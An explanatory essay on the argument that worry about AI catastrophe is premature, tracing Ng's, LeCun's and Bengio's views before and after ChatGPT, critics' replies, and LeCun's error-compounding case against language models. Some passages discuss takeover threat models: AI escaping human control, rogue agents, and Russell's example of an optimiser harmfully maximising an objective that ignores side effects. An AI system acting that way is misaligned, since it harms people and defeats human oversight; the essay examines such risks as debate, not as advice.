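# Is it too early to worry about AI catastrophe if large language models cannot reach general intelligence?

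## What did the premature-worry argument say before 2022?

The premature-worry argument is the claim that catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) is too remote for worry or planning to be useful now. AI researchers have given two main reasons for it. Before 2022, they usually gave the timeline version, that machines as capable as people were decades or centuries away. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Yann LeCun and others argued for the architecture version, that current kinds of AI system cannot reach human level at all because of their design. The architecture version takes its conclusion from the timeline version, so this section starts with the timeline version.

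### Basic terms

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across nearly all kinds of mental work. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Superintelligence is AI far above the human level.

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the survival or development of humanity". Extinction is the clearest case, but people permanently losing control to machines would also count.

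A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, called parameters. It is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It can then write by adding one token after another. The technique is older than ChatGPT. In an essay for Scientific American's *The Rise of AI* (2016), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, described networks that predict the next word of a sentence. A large language model (LLM) is a very big network of this sort, usually trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data or computation without changing its basic design.

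### Ng, LeCun and Bengio on the date

The Mars comparison comes from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have colonised Mars and be dying there from pollution, and someone could ask how anyone can fail to care about those deaths. Ng answered that working on the problem today would not be productive. He said evil AI might come "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", which was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively.

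The interviewer also asked Ng to extrapolate 40 years ahead, assuming faster computers and continued progress. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. Translation systems had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn in some other way. This point about design, of a kind that became central after 2022, helped to explain in 2015 why human-level AI would take a long time.

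Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng did not object to others setting up committees on killer robots, but did not want to sit on one himself. He was much more concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, gave shorter estimates. When Piatetsky (2014) asked him how far AI would go, in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, he answered that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) put questions about superintelligence to LeCun, Bengio and the founders of an AI start-up, and concluded that the common theme in their answers was time. One of the researchers said the field was far from building even a machine with the intelligence of a mouse.

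In a Facebook post of early 2016, LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one would not come "for another few decades". Muehlhauser (2016) quoted the post in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun said much the same to an audience in New York in April 2017. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported his view that researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. A longer extract on the website OODA Loop includes his assurance that no secretive company was going to find a solution within five years.

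LeCun also gave a reason for calm that is easily confused with the timeline argument but is about how advanced AI would behave. In the Facebook post, he said that only a string of stupid engineering mistakes could produce a robot that takes over the world, and he compared such a robot to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate. If that is right, worry would be misplaced even if human-level AI were a year away.

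Bengio is the most interesting of the three because he later explained his thinking. His 2016 essay for Scientific American, "Machines Who Learn", explains deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It contains no argument about catastrophe, but it recounts some history that made long estimates for human-level AI look sensible. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proclaimed that the challenge of AI would be met within a generation, but by the mid-2000s most scientists had almost given up on machines with human-level intelligence.

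In January of the same year, Bengio discussed risk in an interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight 2016). He said that some people were grossly overestimating the progress so far, and that people underestimated how much science remained. He did not expect AI to improve itself out of human control, since machine learning worked by slowly extracting information from millions of examples, one narrow task at a time. Machines could not yet learn well from raw data without human labels, he said. They also did not understand language, by which he meant reading a paragraph and then answering any question about it reasonably, as a person would. "We are still far from that," he said. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio answered "Absolutely". For the foreseeable future, he was more worried about military uses, manipulative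 advertising and lost jobs.

In 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that before ChatGPT, human-level AI had seemed to him plausible but "decades to centuries away". The same year, he told the journalist David Remnick that most researchers had expected it in perhaps 50 years.

The three agreed that the danger was distant, but their views of how distant differed by a factor of ten or more. They also disagreed about what other people should do. A forum post from the period, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, summarized their positions fairly accurately. Ng thought it useless to forecast more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio approved of people thinking about long-term safety. Headlines tended to leave out that difference.

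### The argument in numbered premises

None of the three set the argument out formally. Their remarks fit this reconstruction:

1. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only once it reaches or passes human level.
2. Human-level AI is many decades away, and perhaps centuries.
3. Preparing for it will take much less time than that.
4. Until the design of such AI becomes clearer, nobody can do useful work on making it safe.
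5. Therefore worry and planning are premature now.

Premises 2 and 3 together support the conclusion on grounds of distance, because if there is ample time, waiting does no harm. Premise 4 supports it on grounds of tractability, because if nobody knows what to work on, starting now achieves nothing. Ng's Mars remark combines the two arguments, and listeners could easily miss that they are separate. Participants in a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), noticed the difference. One separated the timing of human-level AI from what he called Ng's short objection, which was that Ng saw no fruitful open problem. Another thought the second point was accurate even for people who had looked into the matter.

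If general intelligence is far off, ignoring the subject for now is justified. The claim that safety work is not yet tractable is a weaker reason not to worry, because people who cannot yet design a safety mechanism can still save money, train students, watch for signs of progress, or ask whether others should build general intelligence so fast.

The claim that safety work was not yet tractable also depended, more than it seemed to, on the claim that human-level AI was far away. Bengio recalled in 2023 that because human-level AI looked so distant, he and his colleagues imagined it would be quite different from current methods, and safety mechanisms for unknown systems seemed difficult to design. Ng likewise inferred from the distance that there was nothing productive to do. A shorter estimate therefore weakens both claims, since a machine that is ten years away will probably resemble machines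 that people can already study.

Some people also doubted premise 1. A commenter on Muehlhauser's blog thought that a narrow system, good at only one thing, might threaten humanity on a comparable scale and would be easier to build. Most of the debate was about premises 2 to 4 and left that possibility aside.

### Replies from people who accepted the long estimate

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted LeCun's date, though he might have been expected to call it too late. He wrote that a few decades was probably right. LeCun had phrased the point as though he were disagreeing with someone, but Muehlhauser said that he and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known case for concern, had been saying the same thing all along.

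This is a good reply to LeCun, because if both sides expect human-level AI in a few decades and only one wants to start work, they must disagree about something other than the date. It doesn't answer Ng, though, because Muehlhauser did not think human-level AI was hundreds or thousands of years away.

Muehlhauser also objected that LeCun had written as if people feared an AGI that someone had designed to be evil. He quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, if a controller's objective is a factory's output, and each extra ton of waste in the river raises output slightly, then even a controller without malice will release as much waste as the pipes can carry, because nothing in the objective counts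 against it. This answers LeCun's separate reason for calm but doesn't address the timeline version of the argument.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, cited the long estimates as evidence that experts saw no threat. In 2016 he surveyed AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change. They also pointed to Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers in the field, in which long estimates were evidently compatible with serious concern. More than half of those respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that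 human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity, and more than half also put the even-odds date for such AI over 25 years away.

Three years later, Russell stated the general principle in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that the right time to worry depends on both when a problem will occur and how long it will take to prepare and carry out a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. They would start at once, because nobody could tell in advance how much time the work needed. Another reason he thought the Mars comparison was false is that it relies on the feeling that people would never try to move billions to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on ever more capable AI. He thought a closer parallel would be a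 plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

The principle is hard to dispute, and it shows that premise 2 doesn't support the conclusion without premise 3. The asteroid analogy is more doubtful, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path, when it would arrive and roughly what they had to do to it. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review of Russell's book on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people had no comparable knowledge of future AI. He thought a warning about it was closer to a warning in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, when nobody could have done much of use. In such cases, he argued, it is usually best to gather general resources and wait until one knows more. Hanson noted that engineers have almost always worked out how to prevent particular failures after they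 had a fairly concrete design, and he saw no reason to do otherwise with AI.

Hanson also objected to how much Russell was asking for. Russell expected superintelligence in about 80 years and thought several major breakthroughs still lay ahead. He quoted with approval the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both thought a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic. Yet Russell also wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. An 80-year estimate is no obstacle to a few researchers starting work, but Hanson wanted a much stronger case than Russell had made for a costly change of direction across an industry.

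Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had partly answered this question in a 2014 essay on when to work on distant risks. He called the main reason for delay nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to know what form it will take and the more likely early work is to address the wrong problem. Specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. A change of course does more good the sooner it happens, and skills, money and recruits accumulate, so Ord thought that work on growth or on finding a better direction could be ten times as valuable if done early. Some research also has to be done in stages, which is another reason to start early, though he was least sure how much this mattered.

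Ord's distinction only partly supports the tractability argument. If he was right, someone who accepted the long estimates in 2014 had a reason to postpone much detailed safety research, but not to postpone everything. He had a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so his advice concerned a wait of decades. If the wait were as long as Ng suggested, even new recruits would have retired long before anyone needed them.

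### Lead time against preparation time

Under Russell's principle, the longest that preparation can be delayed is the lead time (the time left before human-level AI arrives) minus the time that preparation needs. The preparation figure of 20 years below is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one.

| Human-level AI arrives in | Preparation needs | Latest time to start |
|---|---|---|
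| 200 years | 20 years | 180 years from now |
| 50 years | 20 years | 30 years from now |
| 15 years | 20 years | 5 years ago |

If the danger is 50 years away, a person can ignore it for a decade or two and lose nothing, but if the same danger is 15 years away and requires the same preparation, the work is already late. The first row shows why Ng's version of the argument was much more robust than LeCun's. With 200 years to go, preparation could take five times as long as supposed and still leave a century to spare. With "a few decades" there is little room for error, and Muehlhauser and LeCun could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same number.

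Comparing the time left with the time needed to prepare also tests the claim that little useful work can be done yet. Hanson expected people to know a lot more about such machines a decade before they arrived. If preparation takes five years once the design is visible, it is sensible to wait until then. If it takes 20 years, waiting means the work will finish ten years too late, and having nothing useful to do now is a reason for alarm. Hanson's precedent for designing first and fixing failures later comes from technologies whose early failures people survived and could correct. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether AI would allow the same.

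An average hides the uncertainty in real estimates. If someone gives an 80 per cent chance to arrival in 50 years and a 20 per cent chance to arrival in 15, the average is 43 years, which seems to leave 23 years before work must begin. But there is a one-in-five chance that the machines arrive in year 15, eight years before that person has started. According to one participant in the *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* thread, this was the position of Muehlhauser's old institute, which claimed only that nobody should be confident of having enough time, not that human-level AI would come soon. Ord credited his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt with a related point. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each additional piece of work counts for more.

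The long estimates were themselves uncertain. Dafoe and Russell recalled that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. One case proves little about AI, and experts have also predicted advances too early, as Minsky did in 1967. Both cases are reasons not to be confident in a narrow range of dates. This is a problem for the timeline version of the argument, which needs early dates to be very unlikely, because uncertainty alone does not show that they are.

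Bengio's change of mind shows how vulnerable premise 2 was. In 2016 he had treated a machine that could answer any question about a paragraph as a distant goal. By early 2023, after using ChatGPT, he judged that the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. If preparation takes 20 years, that moves the latest starting date from some time in the future to the present or the past. *Broad Timelines* (2026), a more recent essay by the philosopher Ord, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner on how widespread the shift has been. She wrote that before ChatGPT, people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all, and so thought any work on controlling it was premature. Many people now said to have long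 timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

If its date was right, the timeline version of the argument held no matter how human-level AI was built, because the estimate covered every method, whether a neural network, a logic program or a copy of the brain. Ng thought human-level AI would take new algorithms. Bengio told Knight that deep learning would have to be combined with older work on reasoning and logic, and that researchers should pay more attention to the brain. Either of them could have been wrong about what was needed without weakening the conclusion. If nothing would reach human level for 200 years, a critic with a promising new design still had to show that it would take less time than that.

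## How did the argument change after 2022?

The architecture version of the argument appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, at first alongside the timeline version. On 7 April 2023, at an event called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), Ng and LeCun argued against an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng still relied on the timeline version. He thought some sort of AGI might arrive after another 30 or 50 years of exciting progress, and that an AI wily enough to escape human control was implausible for "decades or maybe centuries or maybe even longer". In 2015 he had spoken of hundreds or thousands of years.

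LeCun still expected human-level AI within the next few decades, much as he had in 2016, but he now argued that future AI would not follow the blueprint of ChatGPT and GPT-4. He compared discussing how to make it safe to designing seatbelts for a car that did not exist, and said the discussion was premature until somebody had a blueprint with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence.

Ng had made a similar point in 2015, when he saw nothing productive to do about evil AI. At that time hardly anyone claimed to have a design for human-level AI, so he did not have to argue that none existed. By 2023 some researchers thought GPT-4 was an early version of human-level AI. If they were right, a design existed and people could start working on making it safe. LeCun therefore had to show that language models were the wrong design.

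### LeCun's reasons from 2023 to 2026

Since then LeCun has given three reasons not to worry: human-level AI is years or decades away, language models are the wrong design for it, and people will build advanced AI so that it stays under control. The first two bear on whether worry is premature. The third is a separate reason that he had already given before 2022, though he usually offers it together with the others.

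Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that he told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years. He also argued that advanced AI could be built safely, because it would still run in a data centre with an off switch and people would not build a system they realised was unsafe.

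In an October 2023 Financial Times interview, LeCun called the debate on existential risk "very premature until we have a design" for a system that can learn as well as a cat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). His main reason was the architecture of current models, which he said did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. He said human-level AI would take "several conceptual breakthroughs". The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also suggested AI could be made safe by design, with developers controlling it by giving it "moral character", much as laws govern people.

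In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that language models were "not a path towards human-level intelligence". But when the interviewer asked why he called existential risk preposterous, he gave three other reasons: intelligence brings no desire to dominate, AI would be subservient because people would set its goals, and well-behaved AI would take down any that behaved badly. This suggests that he would still dismiss the risk even if he were wrong about language models.

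He gave all three reasons on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He estimated that it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to build a full system that learns from video, remembers, reasons and plans. He agreed with critics that nobody can control language models, and proposed a different design in which the AI works out its answers by pursuing objectives that include guardrails, such as obeying humans.

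LeCun stated the architecture version of the argument most plainly two months later. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that a departing OpenAI researcher had stressed the need to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that before treating this as urgent, people needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. He thought the sense of urgency showed "an extremely distorted view of reality". The longer text in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* adds that he expected AI to take years to get as smart as cats and more years to get as smart as humans. In another post from about that time, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that it was "too early to worry" and "way too early to regulate".

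In October 2024 Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he used the same phrase for the industry's bet that language models would reach human level. Between those dates, he made similar criticisms of language models. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a May 2025 interview in which he said nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) noted his warning in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end". Before the Brown lecture he had also left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and become executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that had raised over $1 billion to build AI around world models. These models predict how a situation will change after an action, so they can be used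 for planning.

In a lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun combined an argument about AI architecture with a claim about how far away human-level AI is. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he thought that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to it. The university's account doesn't mention extinction, so although his claims could support the argument that it is too early to worry, the account doesn't show him drawing that conclusion. He did say that it might be dangerous to let a system act when it can't predict the results, and he thought this was true of almost all of today's AI agents (systems that take actions on their own).

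In an October 2026 interview, LeCun based his argument on safe design. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Despite the headline, "zero concerns" referred to a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents, which he blamed on poor oversight and called "totally preventable".

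Eleven days later, in Seoul, he opposed calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. A Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), quoted him as saying that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that, given proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. He also said that, apart from mathematics and software development, today's AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated. In January 2024 he had told TIME, without exceptions, that such systems could not invent new things. He had also called language models uncontrollable in 2024, but in Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune them (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers.

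### How much of this was new

LeCun's objection to language models predates ChatGPT. In 2017 he said that machines were "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence. In the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, he published a plan for a different kind of AI. As The Decoder describes it, the plan had six modules, with a world model at the core and others for perception, short-term memory and choosing actions. His claim that AI will have no urge to dominate goes back to his 2019 article, which he brought up in the conversation with Ng.

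After 2022, LeCun needed the claim about design for a different purpose. His earlier rat remark described how far the whole field had to go, and people could agree with it without accepting a theory about language models. He made the cat remarks in 2023 and 2024, when companies were selling language models and describing them as a step towards AGI. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that the models had surprised him by working so well. He called them "an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines.

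His estimates also became a weaker reason for calm. He said "a few decades" in 2016 and again in April 2023, then at least a decade in March 2024. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of his views, gives 5 to 10 years and says success will likely come from designs other than language models. The estimates did not simply fall, since he sounded more cautious at Brown, where he said AI had always proved harder than researchers thought. But anyone who accepts 5 to 10 years needs a reason other than the timeline to think worry is premature.

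The argument therefore changed partly in emphasis. LeCun had long believed that human-level AI needed new ideas. Before 2022, that belief helped explain his estimate that human-level AI was far off, which most of his colleagues shared. Afterwards, he had to use the same belief to defend his estimate against colleagues who had abandoned it.

### The comparison with jet airliners

LeCun often compares AI with aircraft, but the details vary. In Paris he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In the Financial Times interview, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he compared regulating AI now with regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. In the May 2024 post he imagined someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at nearly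 the speed of sound.

He draws two lessons from the comparison. One is that people can't make a machine safe before they know how it works. This supports the architecture version if language models are as different from human-level AI as a propeller plane is from a jet. The other is that once the machine exists, engineers make it safe by refining it for decades, without any general theory of safety. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better turbojet is also a safer one.

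When LeCun used the jet engine comparison in the 2023 interview, TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe flying had killed thousands of passengers. The comparison is therefore open to the same objection as Hanson's precedent, that people can correct only the failures they survive. LeCun answers that a catastrophe will not come without warning. He expects AI to pass through the level of a cat or a parrot first, with people adding guardrails at each stage. He also expects many developers to have systems of similar strength, so that good systems can stop a rogue one. He may be right, but these are forecasts about AI, and the history of jet engines is not evidence for them.

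The dates in LeCun's comparison are less reassuring than they sound. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, nine years after 1930, the year he chose in Paris. Nine years after 2023 would be 2032.

He also uses the comparison to argue both that it is too early to regulate AI and that it is too early to worry about it. The first claim is easier to defend. A government in 1925 could hardly have written rules for jet engines, but it could have trained engineers and paid for research on why aircraft crash.

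### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio for their work on deep learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the same systems. In May 2023 he left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio, who had also cut his estimate, signed the letter that Ng and LeCun opposed. In an interview quoted by Taylor, he said that seeing AI turn into a possible threat had left him feeling "lost".

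In 2023, TIME asked LeCun why he disagreed so sharply with the other two. He replied that Hinton rated language models' intelligence more highly than he did, and was "a little more optimistic" about how they might lead to human-level AI. LeCun said this was why Hinton had suddenly realised that people needed to worry about superintelligent machines.

On this account, researchers' opinions of language models determine when they start to worry. LeCun did not think those opinions also determine whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous. In the same answer, he called the idea that a more intelligent entity would want to take over "just wrong." If he adopted Hinton's opinion of language models, he would lose his reason for calling worry premature, but he could still argue that people can build AI safely.

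LeCun explained Bengio's position differently from Hinton's. Asked in April 2023 why Bengio had signed the letter, LeCun mentioned slightly different political opinions and Bengio's distrust of companies that control technology for profit. Bengio himself said that ChatGPT's command of language made him shorten his estimate, which fits LeCun's explanation of Hinton's position much better.

All three were surprised by how well the models worked. Hinton and Bengio took this as evidence that their old estimates were wrong, while LeCun took it as evidence that fluent language requires less intelligence than people assume. Their disagreement shows that expertise alone doesn't settle the question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares many of LeCun's doubts about language models but is still worried, so such doubts don't always reassure the people who hold them.

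### The premises of the architecture version

LeCun has not set his argument out formally any more than Ng did. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Large language models cannot reach human-level AI, however far developers scale them.
2. No other route to human-level AI is near.
3. Only AI at or above human level can cause an existential catastrophe.
4. Therefore worry about such a catastrophe is premature now.

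LeCun states premise 1 openly and often, but its scope is less clear than it sounds, because "just scaling up" doesn't address systems that combine a language model with search, tools or new kinds of training. Such a system might reach human level without proving him wrong about scaling.

He states premise 2 only some of the time, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because premise 1 rules out only one route. His remarks about it are also hard to reconcile. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he could see a path towards potentially human-level intelligence and hoped that researchers might succeed before he had to retire. In May he denied that anyone had even a hint of a design for something smarter than a cat. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, since promising ideas are not yet a design. But he sees a path and then raised over $1 billion to follow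 it, so he is in a weak position to assure others that no other route is near.

Premise 3 is an assumption. LeCun comes closest to stating it when he talks about existing systems, as when he told TIME that there is "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". That doesn't cover the systems developers might build between now and human-level AI. The premise is also hard to reconcile with his own view of intelligence. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills that nobody can measure on a single scale, and that orangutans are smarter than humans in some ways. If so, an AI could understand the physical world less well than a cat does and still be far better than any person at, say, breaking into computers. To defend premise 3, someone would have to show which skills a catastrophe requires and that AI below human level will lack them.

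Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if preparation can wait. LeCun argues for this explicitly with his comparisons to seatbelts and turbojets.

### El Louadi's version

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. His *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) replied to two works from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warned that superintelligence could soon destroy humanity. He argued that both depend on the same chain of events, in which AI starts to improve itself, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethal goals. He wrote that current generative models are narrow products of statistical training and lack the properties that would make this chain of events plausible.

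His evidence is mostly what had not happened by November 2025. No AI had kept improving itself without human help. In experiments, the gains were modest and levelled off after a cycle or two. People, not models, had devised every major design advance since 2023. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computation, showed smooth progress with no sudden acceleration.

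This claim is weaker than LeCun's premise 1, that language models cannot reach general intelligence, because El Louadi shows mainly that they had not yet done so. He conceded that data up to 2025 "doesn't rule out future acceleration". Progress can also reach a dangerous level without a sudden jump. Some of his evidence for slowing progress is poor. He pointed out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

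El Louadi made an argument similar to LeCun's seatbelt argument, writing that people cannot design ways of governing superintelligence before it exists. He wanted governments to deal with job losses, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies, and he thought talk of extinction distracted them from this. Yet his table of risks put misaligned superintelligence "5-10+ years" away and rated the chance of doing anything about it as near zero. If it could arrive in 5 years and preparation takes longer than that, his table supports starting immediately on whatever work can be done.

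## Why do its defenders say language models cannot reach human-level AI?

The architecture version depends on the premise that language models cannot reach human-level AI however far developers scale them. LeCun gives several technical arguments for this premise, and Gary Marcus has been making another since long before ChatGPT. Such an argument might show that a language model could never do something people do, that it could do it only at great expense, or merely that the models of the day did it badly. To establish the premise, at least one of the arguments has to show impossibility.

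Most of LeCun's arguments are about what he calls a "pure LLM", a model that only produces text one token at a time, without search, tools or an outside checker.

### Accumulating errors

LeCun's best-known argument is one line of algebra. LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, that autoregressive language models "are doomed". Autoregressive models choose each new token based on the tokens already written.

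LeCun argued that the longer a language model's answer is, the less likely it is to be correct. If every token has a probability e of making a correct answer impossible to reach, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct. When e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01 per cent chance. He concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

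The algebra is correct, but the argument also depends on whether it describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and a model never recovers from one. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption in his slides for a seminar at New York University, which included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He also told Lex Fridman that it was "a very strong assumption", as quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. The Harvard slides omit this qualification.

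The assumption that errors are permanent makes the biggest difference. The table keeps e at 0.001 and changes only what happens after an error.

| Length in tokens | No error is ever repaired | 99% of errors are caught at once, the rest are fatal | Each token after an error has a 1% chance of getting back on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 91% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 90% | 91% |
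| 100,000 | effectively zero | 37% | 91% |

Catching 99 per cent of errors makes the workable length a hundred times greater, but the chance of success still falls towards zero as the output grows. If the model can always recover from an error, the chance of success instead levels off at r/(e + r), where r is the chance of recovery at each token. Miranda proposes testing a model of this kind against LeCun's formula.

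An early reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, pointed out that language models sometimes recover from mistakes. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls.

A defender of LeCun could answer that a token counts as an error only if no later text can correct the answer. That makes errors permanent by definition, but it also makes e the rate of uncorrectable errors. We can't infer that rate from a model's ordinary mistakes, and there is no reason for it to stay constant. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a more formal argument, which assumes that more text never brings a wrong answer closer to the right one. This is reasonable for a long number, where one wrong digit spoils the result, but not for a proof whose writer can cross out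 a bad line and start again.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute that every token carries the same risk. They cite measurements showing that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they argue that success depends mainly on getting these key tokens right. If only key tokens can go wrong, each with probability 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 chances to fail and succeeds 41 per cent of the time. That is far better than LeCun's figure, but if the share of key tokens stays at 9 per cent, success still decays exponentially, about eleven times more slowly. Their argument avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, which they offer as a hypothesis and have not fitted to data.

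### Measured errors over long tasks

Experiments since 2025 have shown that errors are not independent, and this is often bad news for language models.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on.

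To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes a model had in its history, the more new ones it made. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still affected them. Qwen3 models that had been trained to write out their reasoning, and did so before each answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

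Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested leading models without tools on increasingly long exercises in replacing letters, adding integers and multiplying strings of quantum operators. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. Hou and colleagues rejected that pattern for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high at first, then collapsed faster than exponentially at lengths from 7 to 344 positions.

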